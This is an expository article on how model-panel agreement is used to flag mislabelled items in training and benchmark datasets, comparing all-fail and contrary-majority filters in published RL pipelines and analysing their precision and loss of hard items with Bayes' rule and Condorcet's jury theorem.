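# Using agreement among AI models to find wrong labels when the models may be wrong

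## What it means when every model disagrees with a label

Developers train and test language models on large collections of items, each of which pairs a task with an answer that counts as correct, called its *label*. A label can be a class name, the reference answer to a maths problem, a judgement that one of two replies is better, or the hidden tests that grade a program. Some labels are wrong, and checking them by hand takes a lot of expert time, so many teams run a set of models on every item and discard the items where the models' answers disagree with the label. This removes items with wrong labels, but it also removes correctly labelled items that the models have not learned to answer, which may be the ones a model in training would learn most from.

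A question about stroke patients shows how hard it can be to tell a wrong label from a mistake that all the models share. It comes from *PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019), a set of yes, no or maybe questions based on the titles and abstracts of biomedical papers. The question is whether the Barthel index, a score of how well a patient copes with everyday activities such as washing and walking, is on its own an adequate measure of long-term outcome after a stroke. The label is "yes". In *From Small to Large* (2026), Nananukul and Kejriwal gave the question to twelve models from six companies, and all twelve answered "no".

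The label came from a careful process. For each item in PubMedQA, one annotator read the whole abstract and another read it without its conclusion. They discussed any disagreement and dropped the item if they could not settle it. Models also get the abstract without its conclusion. This item comes from *Longer Term Quality-of-Life and Outcome in Stroke Patients*, for which Wilkinson and colleagues (1997) interviewed 106 people about five years after a first stroke. The index correlated strongly with physical functioning (0.81) but only weakly with life satisfaction (0.36) and the effect of emotional problems on daily life (0.22). In the conclusion, which the models did not see, Wilkinson and colleagues still wrote that the index should remain the standard measure for long-term follow-up and that it might serve as a proxy for other measures.

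At least four explanations fit the twelve answers. The label may be wrong, because a strict reader could call that hedged conclusion a "maybe". The question may be ambiguous, because a measure that is adequate for following a population of patients may be inadequate for describing how one patient feels. The label may be right but the item hard, because the answerer has to guess the researchers' conclusion from a range of correlations. (A single human annotator working without the conclusions scored 78% on PubMedQA.) Or the label may be right and contradict something the models have learned. Asking in a title whether a measure is adequate "alone" suggests that the answer will be no, and a model trained on thousands of abstracts may have picked up that pattern, though this is a guess for this item.

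Other datasets have clearer cases. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), all twelve models, including three frontier systems, scored zero in Bengali on a small round of translated questions. Inspecting the source text and its translations revealed a defective item, which an automatic check had missed because the numbers matched in every language version. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), all fifteen models missed 5 of 305 closed questions. Some of the hardest questions refer to a document that the prompt does not include, so no model could answer them. Others depend on court rulings more recent than the models' training data. Questions with a missing document can be deleted without loss, but deleting one about a recent ruling removes from the test a fact that the models don't know.

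When only some models disagree with a label, their relative strength helps show whether the item is hard or the label is wrong. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, ran 114 models on seven benchmarks (public test sets for comparing models) and examined how answers to each item varied with the models' general ability. An item is probably just hard if stronger models match its label more often, but the label is suspect if they match it less often. When every model gives the same answer, there is no such trend, and Land and Bikel had to remove these items before fitting their statistical model. They treat unanimous disagreement with the label as a separate sign of error. They also acknowledge that an item strong models keep missing may be ambiguous or too hard for even the best models in the set.

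### Two kinds of filter

A *panel* is the set of models whose answers a pipeline compares with the label. Repeated samples from one model also count as a panel. A *label error* is a label that is wrong for the item as stated, including tests that reject correct programs. An item's *pass rate* is the share of the panel's attempts that match the label, and a *never-solved item* has a pass rate of zero. Whether an item is never-solved depends on the panel and the number of attempts. For example, a model that gets a problem right one time in twenty will fail all of eight attempts about 66% of the time, and all of sixteen about 44% of the time.

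An *all-fail filter* discards an item when no answer from the panel matches the label. A *contrary-majority filter* discards or relabels an item when most of the panel agree on one answer that differs from the label. An item can trigger both filters or just one. If twelve models give twelve different answers and none matches the label, only the all-fail filter applies. If three models match the label and the other nine agree on a different answer, only the contrary-majority filter applies.

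The contrary-majority filter uses more information, since it considers which answers the models gave as well as the fact that they missed the label. When a problem is too hard for the models, their answers will often differ, but when the label is wrong, they can all still find the true answer. Agreement is stronger evidence when more answers were possible. Suppose that twelve models all miss the label and pick at random among the remaining options. On a yes/no/maybe question, two options remain, and eight or more models will choose the same one 39% of the time. With four original options, the figure is about 6%, and for a problem whose answer could be any number, it is close to zero.

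When models all disagree with a label, they agree with each other far more often than they would by guessing at random. All twelve of Nananukul and Kejriwal's models disagreed with the label on 107 of 3,076 medical questions, and on 94 of those at least eight models chose the same answer. They may have agreed because they were right, or because they made a *shared error*, meaning that several models gave the same wrong answer to the same item. A filter that only counts votes can't distinguish a shared error from a label error.

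A question that spread online in early 2026 shows how models can agree on a wrong answer. Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? They should drive, because the car has to be there. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), the person who posted the question had tried it on four assistants, and all four answered "walk". *The Model Says Walk* (2026) then tested seven models on controlled versions, and six of them preferred walking in all six phrasings of the car-wash question. Masking the distance moved every model toward driving, so the short distance had made them all more likely to answer "walk", even though the goal ruled it out. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) classes this shared weakness as salience bias, in which an explicit cue outweighs an unstated requirement.

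Suppose a dataset contained this question with the correct label, "drive". A contrary-majority filter using those seven models would discard the question by six votes to one. An all-fail filter uses less information but would correctly keep it, because the seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, recommended driving.

### Flag precision and loss rate

Two numbers measure how well a filter works, and a filter can do well on one and badly on the other. *Flag precision* is the share of flagged items whose labels are wrong. *Loss rate* is the share of correctly labelled items of a given kind, such as hard ones, that the filter discards. The counts below are invented.

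| Kind of item | In the dataset | Discarded | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label, ordinary item | 9,450 | 2 | 9,448 |
| Correct label, hard item | 50 | 38 | 12 |
| Wrong label | 500 | 360 | 140 |
| Total | 10,000 | 400 | 9,600 |

Of the 400 discarded items, 360 had wrong labels, which gives a flag precision of 90%. The filter also discards less than half a percent of all correct labels. But it discards 38 of the 50 hard items, a loss rate of 76%. Precision is still high because hard items are rare compared with wrong labels, so losing most of them adds few false alarms. Precision also depends on how many labels in the dataset are wrong. If 50 labels were wrong instead of 500, and the filter caught them at the same rate, precision would drop to about 47% while the loss rate on hard items stayed at 76%.

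Precision is easier to estimate because someone only has to check the flagged items, but the estimate depends heavily on who checks them. Land and Bikel report that 95% of the 200 items their method ranked as most suspicious were mislabelled. A language model produced the reference verdicts by combining the judgements of several strong models. If those models share a misconception, a correct label that contradicts it will be counted as an error the method found.

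Nananukul and Kejriwal ran into the same limit. They had a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, judge the labels without seeing the other models' answers, and a second reviewer, instructed to defend the published label, re-examined every flag. Flags stood on 65 of the 107 questions that all twelve models missed. Only 19 of those were for a wrong or outdated label; the other 46 were for an ambiguous or flawed question or an equally defensible alternative answer. Flagging every question that all the models missed therefore has a precision of 18% if only wrong or outdated labels count, and 61% if all 65 flags do. Requiring at least eight models to agree on one other answer raises the second figure only to 63%. Opus 5.5 did not flag labels indiscriminately, since it flagged none of 60 questions that every model had solved. But no clinician ruled on the flagged questions, and Nananukul and Kejriwal describe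 them as needing review, not as confirmed errors.

Jin and colleagues estimated that PubMedQA's rate of wrong labels could be as low as 1%, or about 5 of the 500 questions in its test set. All twelve models disagreed with the labels on 42 of those questions. If the estimate is right, most of those 42 labels are correct. However, the estimate comes from multiplying the error rates of two annotators, which assumes that they err independently. A misleading sentence in an abstract could have led both to the same wrong answer.

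Loss rate is harder to measure because it requires identifying hard items without relying on the panel. If "hard" means that no model on the panel solved the item, an all-fail filter has a loss rate of 100% by definition.

### Suspected errors and missing signal

Many of these filters prepare data for *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). A model attempts a problem, and a program compares the attempt with the label or runs the tests. An attempt that matches the label or passes the tests typically earns a reward of 1, and any other attempt earns 0. Training then makes rewarded attempts more likely and unrewarded ones less likely. No person grades the attempts during the run, so a wrong label directly affects the reward.

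Group-based methods such as Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) have the model attempt each problem several times, then subtract the group's average reward from each attempt's reward to get that attempt's *advantage*. If one of eight attempts succeeds, the average reward is 1/8, so the success gets an advantage of 7/8 and each failure gets −1/8. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is 0 and the problem contributes nothing to the update.

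Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which for *k* successes in *G* attempts is √(*k*(*G* − *k*))/*G*. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that this standard deviation also determines the size of the problem's learning signal. For eight attempts, the standard deviation is 0.5 with four successes, 0.33 with one, and zero with none.

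A pipeline can drop an item with a pass rate of zero for two separate reasons. The label may be wrong, or the item may use computing time without giving GRPO any signal. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) justifies leaving out such prompts by the zero-advantage calculation alone and does not claim that their labels are wrong. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its reasoning model, drops uniform groups for lack of signal and separately applies a contrary-majority filter for suspected errors.

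A team should respond differently to a problem that gives no training signal and one with a wrong label. A lack of signal can be temporary, because a model may start to solve the problem after more training. Leaving the problem out of one batch loses little, whereas deleting it from the dataset rules out any later benefit. More training does not fix a wrong label. A team cannot tell from the pass rate alone which kind of problem it has. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited software tasks in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* and found that 74% of the never-solved tasks had a test that rejects correct fixes, or 83% counting the tasks they later repaired.

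The lack of signal also comes from the scoring rule, not the item. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) replaces the group average with a fixed score, +1 for a success and −1 for a failure, so a group of failures still changes the model. On average, this change raises the chance that at least one attempt in a group succeeds. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) keeps the group average and gives the model the opening of a reference solution. Ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of the paper's hard problems within sixteen attempts, and the partial solutions made a substantial fraction of the rest learnable. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that training checkpoints performed worse when every attempt failed on a larger share of problems (a correlation of −0.86), although a weaker checkpoint would fail more problems anyway.

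Wrong labels do more harm when a model learns from problems it never solves. Under ordinary GRPO, a wrong label that no attempt matches wastes computing time but does no other direct harm. Under the +1/−1 rule, a model that keeps finding the correct answer to a mislabelled problem gets −1 every time, so training pushes it away from that answer. Teams that want to learn from never-solved problems therefore have more reason to check the labels.

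Judging filtering therefore requires knowing both what share of the discarded items had correct labels and what a model would have learned from those items. The Colombian question with the missing document may well have a correct label, but a model could learn little from it except to guess. The car-wash question would have corrected an error that six of seven models made, but a majority vote among those same models would have deleted it.

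## What published training pipelines discard

*Magistral* describes how Mistral used both kinds of filter to choose maths problems for training its first reasoning model. The team began with about 699,000 problems and removed those a program could not grade reliably, such as proofs and questions with several parts, which left 501,000. An existing model, Mistral Large 2, then attempted each problem 16 times, and the team dropped the problems it never solved or solved too easily. The team trained a 24-billion-parameter model on the remaining problems by reinforcement learning, to be used only as a grader. This stronger model made 16 attempts at every problem in the original set, including those dropped in the first pass. The team again removed the easiest and the never-solved problems, then removed any problem where a majority of the samples agreed on an answer that contradicted the reference.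 This left 38,000 problems, about 8% of the 501,000.

The team added the second pass because Mistral Large 2, used in the first, would probably have discarded many difficult but valid problems as unsolvable. The share of valid problems that an all-fail filter discards depends on the strength of its panel, and that applies to the second model too. Mistral does not report how many problems the second model solved that the first never did. That number would have been a rough minimum for the first filter's losses, since a label that a better model can match is usually correct.

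The order of the steps also matters. When Mistral applied its contrary-majority filter, every remaining problem had a label that at least one of the 16 samples matched. If a majority means nine or more samples, the filter removed problems with between one and seven matches. GRPO can learn from these problems because their rewards are mixed. When the label is right, they are valuable because the model usually makes the same mistake and training would reward the few correct attempts. If the label is wrong, training would reward an occasional wrong answer and discourage the usual right one. Zhang and colleagues likewise conclude that the label errors that affect a model in training are in tasks whose attempts receive different rewards. Mistral therefore had good reason to look for errors here. But all 16 samples came from one model, so they could easily repeat the same mistake, and Mistral reports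 no human check of the problems it removed.

For programming problems, Mistral ran each test on all the solutions collected from coding contests and discarded tests on which the outputs varied too much. Where the outputs mostly agreed but no solution passed, the team assumed that the test was wrong and replaced its expected output with the most common one. Agreement among these solutions is better evidence than a vote among samples from one model, because the solutions already counted as correct. But if the contestants all overlooked the same unusual case, the replacement would turn a valid test of that case into one that rejects correct programs.

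### Skipping a problem or deleting it

Some pipelines skip a problem only temporarily. In *DAPO* (2025), a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University introduced *dynamic sampling*. The model attempts each problem in a batch 16 times, and the program skips problems with all successes or all failures, drawing new ones until the batch is full. The team skips these problems because they give no training signal, and makes no claim about wrong labels. A skipped problem stays in the dataset and may be drawn again. Adding dynamic sampling raised the model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 42 to 50. But the rule also skips problems with all successes, so the gain does not show whether skipping the failures helped.

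A problem can stay in the dataset but hardly ever contribute to training, because a model that rarely solves it will usually fail all 16 attempts. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises DAPO for this, arguing that a fixed number of attempts biases training toward problems of medium difficulty. It proposes making more attempts at harder problems.

In *Kimi-Dev*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) set aside software tasks that their model failed in all 16 attempts. Once the model's success rate on the remaining tasks passed a threshold, they brought back the excluded tasks on which it had improved. Some of the tasks came from SWE-Gym, where Zhang and colleagues found that most never-solved tasks had faulty tests. With this method, hard tasks can return as the model improves, while tasks with faulty tests will mostly stay out, and no one has to tell them apart in advance. However, a valid task will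 also stay out if the model never learns to solve it by training on the others. Mistral also brought back some harder problems that it had filtered out at earlier stages.

After each pass through the training data, *SRPO* (2025), from the Kwaipilot team at Kuaishou, removed problems that the model had solved on every attempt but kept those it had always failed, because an improved model might solve some of them. However, before training, the team had checked model-generated solutions against the reference answers or up to ten tests and dropped the problems whose solutions failed, so problems too hard for the models at that stage never reached training.

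Inclusion AI's *Ring-lite* (2025) is unusual in using human experts to annotate answers. Models of several sizes also attempted each problem, and the team excluded any problem that failed either the expert check or the model check. A problem that the models failed was therefore excluded even if the experts had confirmed its label. The team later dropped problems that neither its own distilled model nor the much larger DeepSeek-R1 could solve, for lack of training signal. For programming problems, it used a check that did not depend on models' abilities. It kept a problem only if at least one accepted contest solution passed all the tests, which shows that the problem can be solved and that the tests accept at least one good program.

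Other teams use an all-fail filter and describe the discarded items differently. *Closing the Data Loop* (2026) first keeps only the problems that a small model fails four times out of four, leaving 815,300. It then removes those that a stronger model cannot solve in five attempts, leaving 459,600. It describes the 44% removed in the second step as "over-difficult or ambiguous", but these two faults need opposite treatment. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) uses repeated failure to test the answer key, because its developers had noticed wrong keys in their data. They accepted a key if a solution by the model GPT-OSS-120B matched it. The first attempt confirmed about 80% of the keys, and four more attempts confirmed another 8%. The remaining 12% must include both wrong keys and questions too hard for GPT-OSS-120B, in unknown proportions.

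### Letting models correct the labels

A pipeline can also use models' answers to replace a label. Zhai and Chen (2026), in *Teach Me After You Learn It*, needed reliable science questions to test a training method. They chose part of SciKnowEval, a set of four-option questions in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics, and found obvious defects in it, such as a piece of the question printed as one of the answers. They had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 judge every question independently and applied three rules:

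- If both models chose the same option, it became the label, whether or not it had been before.
- If both found no correct option and worked out the same answer, Zhai and Chen wrote that answer into the labelled option.
- If the models reached different conclusions, Zhai and Chen removed the question.

Zhai and Chen relabelled 28 of 3,901 training questions, rewrote 68 and removed 177. Physics accounted for 196 of these 273 changes. By their own counts, a larger share of the test set was affected, although they describe it as far less affected. They changed or removed 7.6% of the test questions, compared with 7.0% of the training questions. In physics, the shares were 38% and 27%.

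Some of the corrections are easy to confirm. One question asks for the molar mass of the amino acid proline, which is about 115.13 grams per mole. The original label was 118.15, and the models chose 115.15. The removals are more doubtful, because the third rule applies even when one of the two models agrees with the label, so it discards correctly labelled questions that only one of these strong models can answer. Losing a few such questions may not matter much for the small models that Zhai and Chen were training, which have 4 and 8 billion parameters, but it would matter more for a model close in ability to the two judges.

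Relabelling also carries a risk that removal does not, because if both models make the same mistake, a wrong label replaces a correct one and stays in the training data. Nine people with at least a bachelor's degree, working in three groups, checked 100 randomly chosen questions from Zhai and Chen's curated set and accepted 99.3% of the answers on average. But Zhai and Chen had altered only 108 of the 4,137 questions they kept. If the sample came from all of these, it would contain only about two or three altered questions. Nearly all the labels checked would then be ones the models had never disputed, and none would come from the removed questions.

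*MM-DataLoop* (2026) tried rewriting the labels in a collection of questions about images, which changed about 87% of the answers. After inspecting the results, the project kept the original answers and instead removed the 31% of examples that a verifier flagged with a confidence of at least 0.9. It also tried a general quality score, which rated 82.6% of 192,000 maths examples as low-quality. Inspection linked the low scores to short answers, which averaged 20 characters, so filtering by the score would have discarded most of the set because of its format.

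The table compares the main pipelines. "None reported" means that the developers describe no human check of the filter's decisions.

| Pipeline | Panel | Rule | Action | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Magistral*, maths | 16 samples from one model, in each of two passes | Never solved or too easy; after the second pass, also a majority against the label | Drop, with some harder problems restored later | None reported |
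| *Magistral*, code | Collected contest solutions | Outputs agree but no solution passes the test | Replace the expected output | None reported |
| *DAPO* | 16 samples from the model in training | All right or all wrong | Skip for this batch | None reported |
| Yang and colleagues | 16 samples from the model in training | No success | Set aside, restore if the model improves | None reported |
| *SRPO*, before training | Model-generated solutions | Solution fails the check | Drop | None reported |
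| *SRPO*, during training | 32 samples from the model in training | All wrong | Keep | None reported |
| *Ring-lite* | Models of several sizes, then a distilled model and DeepSeek-R1 | Fails model or expert check; later, unsolved by both models | Drop | Experts annotated answers |
| Zhai and Chen | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 | Both agree against the label, or the two disagree | Relabel or rewrite; remove if they disagree | Nine people checked 100 kept questions |

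### The missing counts

None of the developers in the table describes an audit of the items its filter removed, so no one can calculate a flag precision or a loss rate from their reports. Mistral's difficulty filtering removed 463,000 maths problems because they were too easy, the models never solved them, or the majority answer contradicted the label, but *Magistral* gives only the total. No one can infer the missing figures from the finished models' benchmark scores either, because each team also changed many other parts of its training.

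*OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) gives a rare breakdown for OCRia-1, a model that transcribes document pages. Its developers sampled each candidate page eight times and set aside 6,096 pages on which the samples agreed. The model had already transcribed 4,713 of these correctly and did uniformly badly on 1,215. The developers attributed the agreement on the other 168 to suspect reference transcriptions. Suspected label errors therefore made up 12% of the 1,383 pages that the model had not already transcribed correctly. Among Zhang and colleagues' never-solved software tasks, the share of label errors was 74%. The two figures come from different kinds of data and different standards of proof, since a suspect reference is not a confirmed error. Even so, the gap is wide enough to make it unsafe to assume that never-solved items in a new dataset are mostly mislabelled or mostly hard. The developers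 trained the final model on the full corpus because removing the 6,096 pages had given mixed results.

*Sage-Med* (2026), which describes a medical model, uses eight responses to estimate how often the model succeeds on each question with a fixed answer. Depending on the success rate, the procedure may send a question for further selection or review, or keep it to preserve an existing skill. The instructions warn against automatically treating failure as a sign that a question is hard and useful.

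### When the label is a preference

Filtering is harder to judge when the label records which of two replies a person preferred. Developers use these preferences to train a *reward model*, which scores each reply, and then train a language model to produce replies that score highly. The usual method predicts the chance that a person prefers one reply using only the difference between the two scores. When people are divided, the reward model can give the two replies similar scores, but it cannot represent two groups of people with opposite tastes.

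Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe an influential early method in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. They trained ten reward models on the same human judgements from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness. For each pair of replies, they subtracted the rejected reply's score from the chosen reply's score and averaged the result over the ten models. The average was negative for about 25% of the pairs, meaning the models scored the rejected reply higher on average even though they had trained on the human choice. Wang and colleagues treated the 20% of pairs with the lowest averages as incorrectly labelled and flipped their labels.

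They had some evidence for doing so. A reward model trained only on the disputed pairs did worse than chance at predicting held-out judgements, and flipping the labels improved it. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 95.6% of the 500 validation pairs that the ten models supported most strongly, but only 16.4% of the 500 they supported least. However, minority preferences would produce the same results, because they also conflict with most other people's judgements and GPT-4 may share the majority's taste.

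A minority judgement can easily look like an error. Suppose every pair of replies divides people 75 to 25 and nobody makes a mistake. Two people chosen at random would then agree 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues cite about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers as a sign of noisy labels. A quarter of the labels would also contradict the majority, the same share that the ten models disputed. Real pairs vary and real annotators do make mistakes, so this calculation does not estimate the number of errors in HH-RLHF, but it shows that both published figures are compatible with a dataset that contains no errors.

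Another of their results suggests that the disputed labels were not all random slips. Reward models trained without flipping scored higher on the original human validation labels than those trained with it. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the models had learned the noise. But a model cannot predict random slips in judgements it was not trained on. Either some of the disputed labels followed a pattern, such as a bias common among annotators or a real minority preference, or the flipping had made correct labels wrong.

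Later work judges other methods against the flipped labels. *RLTHF* (2025) flips 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% of those in TL;DR, a set of preferences between summaries, wherever a reward model disagrees with them. It uses the flipped labels as the ground truth for all its experiments, so every human judgement the reward model disagreed with counts as an error. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) avoids this by flipping labels deliberately, so that the errors are known, and testing how well reward models perform despite them. However, such artificial flips do not reproduce the consistent tastes of a minority.

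*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compares 13 ways of cleaning preference data on four datasets. In one approach, six public reward models vote, and a label counts as unreliable if more than half of them score the rejected reply above the chosen one. Removing those pairs gave the highest average reward on all four datasets, while flipping their labels gave a lower reward than no cleaning on three of the four. On the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, the average reward was 6.3 without cleaning, 8.5 with removal and 3.2 with flipping. A more cautious rule, which removed only the pairs where all six models scored the rejected reply higher, also did worse than no cleaning on PKU-SafeRLHF, with an average reward of 3.3.

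To see why flipping did so badly, Yeh and Li read 50 pairs that the majority vote had flagged in one dataset. Many had a poor prompt, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product data, so neither reply could be much good. Some of the flagged labels were correct. Yeh and Li acknowledge that, without a ground truth for preferences, they could not measure how many unreliable labels each method missed or how many good ones it flagged. Instead, they trained models on the cleaned data and used another reward model and GPT-4o to score the replies. If those scorers tend to score replies the way the six voting models do, removing minority judgements would look like an improvement.

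Asking several people about the same pair would help separate careless mistakes from minority preferences. Other people should rarely repeat a careless mistake, but a preference shared by a quarter of people should keep appearing.

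## What probability theory says agreement can prove

When five models all disagree with an item's label, this suggests that the label is wrong, because otherwise all five made a mistake on the same item. The strength of this evidence depends on how often the same five models would all get a correctly labeled item wrong. That rate can differ by a factor of almost a thousand between two panels whose members are equally accurate.

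### Flag precision from Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule turns that number into a flag precision. For an all-fail filter,

precision = P(wrong) × P(all fail | wrong) ÷ [P(wrong) × P(all fail | wrong) + P(correct) × P(all fail | correct)]

The vertical bar means "given that the label is". The numerator counts the mislabelled items that the filter catches, and the denominator adds the correctly labelled ones that it discards by mistake.

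In an invented example, a panel of five models is tested on a dataset of 10,000 items, 500 of them mislabelled. All five models fail together on 95% of the mislabelled items, so the filter catches 475. On the other 25, at least one model happens to repeat the label's mistake. Of the 9,500 correctly labelled items, 3%, or 285, are hard. Each model fails a hard item 80% of the time and any of the other 9,215 items 10% of the time. A model's failure rate over all correctly labelled items is therefore 0.03 × 0.8 + 0.97 × 0.1 = 12.1%.

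A team that knew only this average might assume that the five models fail independently. The chance that all five fail a correct item would then be 0.121⁵, or about 1 in 39,000. The filter would discard an average of 0.25 correct items, and its precision would be 475/475.25, or about 99.9%.

That calculation spreads the failures evenly over all the items, but they are concentrated on the hard ones. All five models fail a hard item with probability 0.8⁵ = 0.328, so the filter loses 93 of the 285 hard items with correct labels, or 33%. All five almost never fail the same ordinary item (0.1⁵ is 1 in 100,000). Precision is therefore 475/568.5, or 84%.

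Even this result assumes that each model independently has a 20% chance of solving a hard item. If the models instead all fail on the same hard items, five models give no more information about hard items than one. The filter then discards 80% of the hard items, or 228, and precision falls to 475/703, or 68%.

Hard items may also be much more common, as they would be in a dataset at the limit of what models can do. If 30% of the correct items are hard, there are 2,850 of them, and the filter discards 2,280 when the models fail together. Precision is then 475/2,755, or 17%, which means the filter discards almost five correct items for each wrong one.

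| Assumption about the correct items | Correct items discarded | Flag precision | Loss rate, hard items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures at the average rate of 12.1% | 0.25 | 99.9% | Close to zero |
| 3% hard, independent failures on each item | 93 | 84% | 33% |
| 3% hard, models fail hard items together | 228 | 68% | 80% |
| 30% hard, independent failures on each item | 934 | 34% | 33% |
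| 30% hard, models fail hard items together | 2,280 | 17% | 80% |

The 95% figure for mislabelled items has little effect on precision. If it were 80%, precision in the third row would only drop from 68% to 64%. A team can't tell which of the first three rows applies from the models' separate scores on correctly labelled items, because every model fails 12.1% of those items in all three. The team has to count how often the models fail *together* on items whose labels someone has checked.

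A larger panel helps only if the models' failures on hard items are at least partly independent. Using ten models instead of five, while catching the same 475 wrong labels, would reduce the second row's lost items from 93 to 31 and raise its precision to 94%, but would not change the third row.

A filter can also require the models to agree on one answer. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Ning Liu (2026) derives a formula for the chance that every model gives the same wrong answer. It is the chance that they all fail, multiplied by *s* once for each model, where *s* is the probability that a failing model picks the most tempting wrong answer. In the second row of the table, the five models agree on a wrong answer for about 3 of the 285 hard items if *s* is 0.5, and for 55 if *s* is 0.9. This kind of filter is much safer in some subjects than in others. The models Liu tested never shared a wrong answer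 on 60 competition maths problems, but they did on 3% of graduate-level science questions. The rate also varies within maths. It was 4% on a set of olympiad problems, though some of those cases may be due to wrong reference answers.

### Condorcet's jury theorem and shared evidence

The classic argument for trusting a majority is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that voters choose between two answers, that each voter is right with the same probability above one half, and that their votes are independent. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right rises with the number of voters and approaches 1 (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties). If each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time with five voters and 95% with fifteen.

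Models' votes may not be independent even when no model sees another's answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that separating voters only stops them from influencing one another. Their votes can still be correlated through common causes, such as shared evidence. For language models, the obvious common causes are the wording of the item and the overlap in their training data.

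*A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2002) describes a jury in which the truth produces one body of evidence and each juror interprets it independently. The evidence usually points to the truth but sometimes misleads, as when the wind blows an innocent person's hair onto the scene of a crime. Adding jurors makes the majority more likely to reach the best interpretation of the evidence, but it doesn't make the evidence less misleading. As the jury grows, the chance of a correct verdict therefore approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading.

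Suppose that the evidence is misleading on 10% of questions, and that each model independently follows the evidence 70% of the time. A single model is then right on 66% of all questions and a majority of fifteen on 86%, but no panel can exceed 90%. On the misleading questions, adding models increases the error rate, from 70% for a single model to 84% for a majority of five and 95% for a majority of fifteen. A contrary-majority filter, which removes items whose label the majority contradicts, therefore loses more of these counterintuitive items as the panel grows.

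An all-fail filter behaves in the opposite way on the same questions, discarding 17% with five models and 0.5% with fifteen. This holds only if the models interpret the evidence independently. If they share an interpretation as well as the evidence, the filter discards 70% of the questions regardless of the number of models.

Treating each kind of evidence separately rarely saves Condorcet's conclusion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia. Votes become independent only when everything the voters share is held fixed, but some of the situations fixed in this way will be misleading, and in those the voters do worse than chance. One can therefore defend the assumption of independence or the assumption of competence, but seldom both.

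A majority vote can also be less accurate than its best voter when voters differ in ability, because weak voters can outvote a strong one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3% on the Colombian legal questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

Beyond a certain point, more unanimous agreement can make a conclusion less likely to be true. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) models a police line-up in which a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. There is also a 1% chance that the line-up is biased, in which case witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. Starting from even odds, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% with three agreeing witnesses, so no number of them can establish guilt with 95% certainty. It falls to 59%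 with ten, because witnesses this unreliable would hardly ever all agree unless the line-up were biased.

The same thing can happen to a filter that requires every model to give the same answer. In this example, the models share one wrong answer on 228 of the dataset's 285 hard items. The 500 mislabelled items are otherwise ordinary, and each model independently finds the true answer to them 90% of the time. Five models will all find it on 295 of these items, which gives a precision of 56%. Fifteen models will all find it on only 103, while still agreeing on the 228 shared errors, so precision drops to 31%. Accepting a bare majority of the fifteen would catch practically all 500 and bring precision back to 69%. When many models answer independently, at least one will often disagree, so requiring unanimity favours items on which their answers are not independent.

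### How many independent models a panel is worth

A common way to express dependence is the *effective panel size*, the number of independent models that would give an equally precise average. Record each model's result on an item as 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. If *n* models are equally accurate and every pair has the same error correlation *r*, the variance of their average is 1 + (*n* − 1)*r* times what it would be for independent models. Dividing the panel by this factor gives

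effective size = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0, a panel of *n* models counts as *n* independent models, and with *r* = 1 it counts as one. Fifteen models with *r* = 0.5 count as 15/8, or about 1.9. As *n* grows, the formula approaches 1/*r*, so a thousand such models would count as slightly less than 2. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) studied this idea for sources whose estimates have correlated errors.

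Real panels can be about this bad. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimated that nine models from seven families counted as about 2.2 independent votes when they judged whether one sentence follows from another.

The formula assumes that all models are equally accurate and that every pair is equally correlated, but in practice people use the average correlation of a mixed panel. More seriously, the formula describes the variance of an average, while a filter depends on the rare cases in which every model fails. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) warn in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that the effective size does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

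The running example shows how misleading the effective size can be. When the models fail hard items independently, the error correlation among the correct items is 0.13, the effective size is 3.3, and the filter loses 93 hard items. When they fail hard items together, the correlation and effective size are similar, at 0.18 and 2.9, but the filter loses 228. In the second case, a team that treated its panel as 2.9 independent models with the average failure rate would expect to lose about 20 correct items and would estimate precision at 96%, when it is 68%.

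The average accuracy and the correlation together still don't determine how many correct items all the models will fail. Ning Liu's formula assumes that difficulty varies smoothly from item to item, following a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1). Given the example's 12.1% failure rate and correlation of 0.13, it predicts that all five models will fail about 17 correct items. They actually fail 93, because the example's difficulty is concentrated in a small group of very hard items. The number of correct items an all-fail filter flags depends on how many are very hard, and an average over pairs of models gives little information about that.

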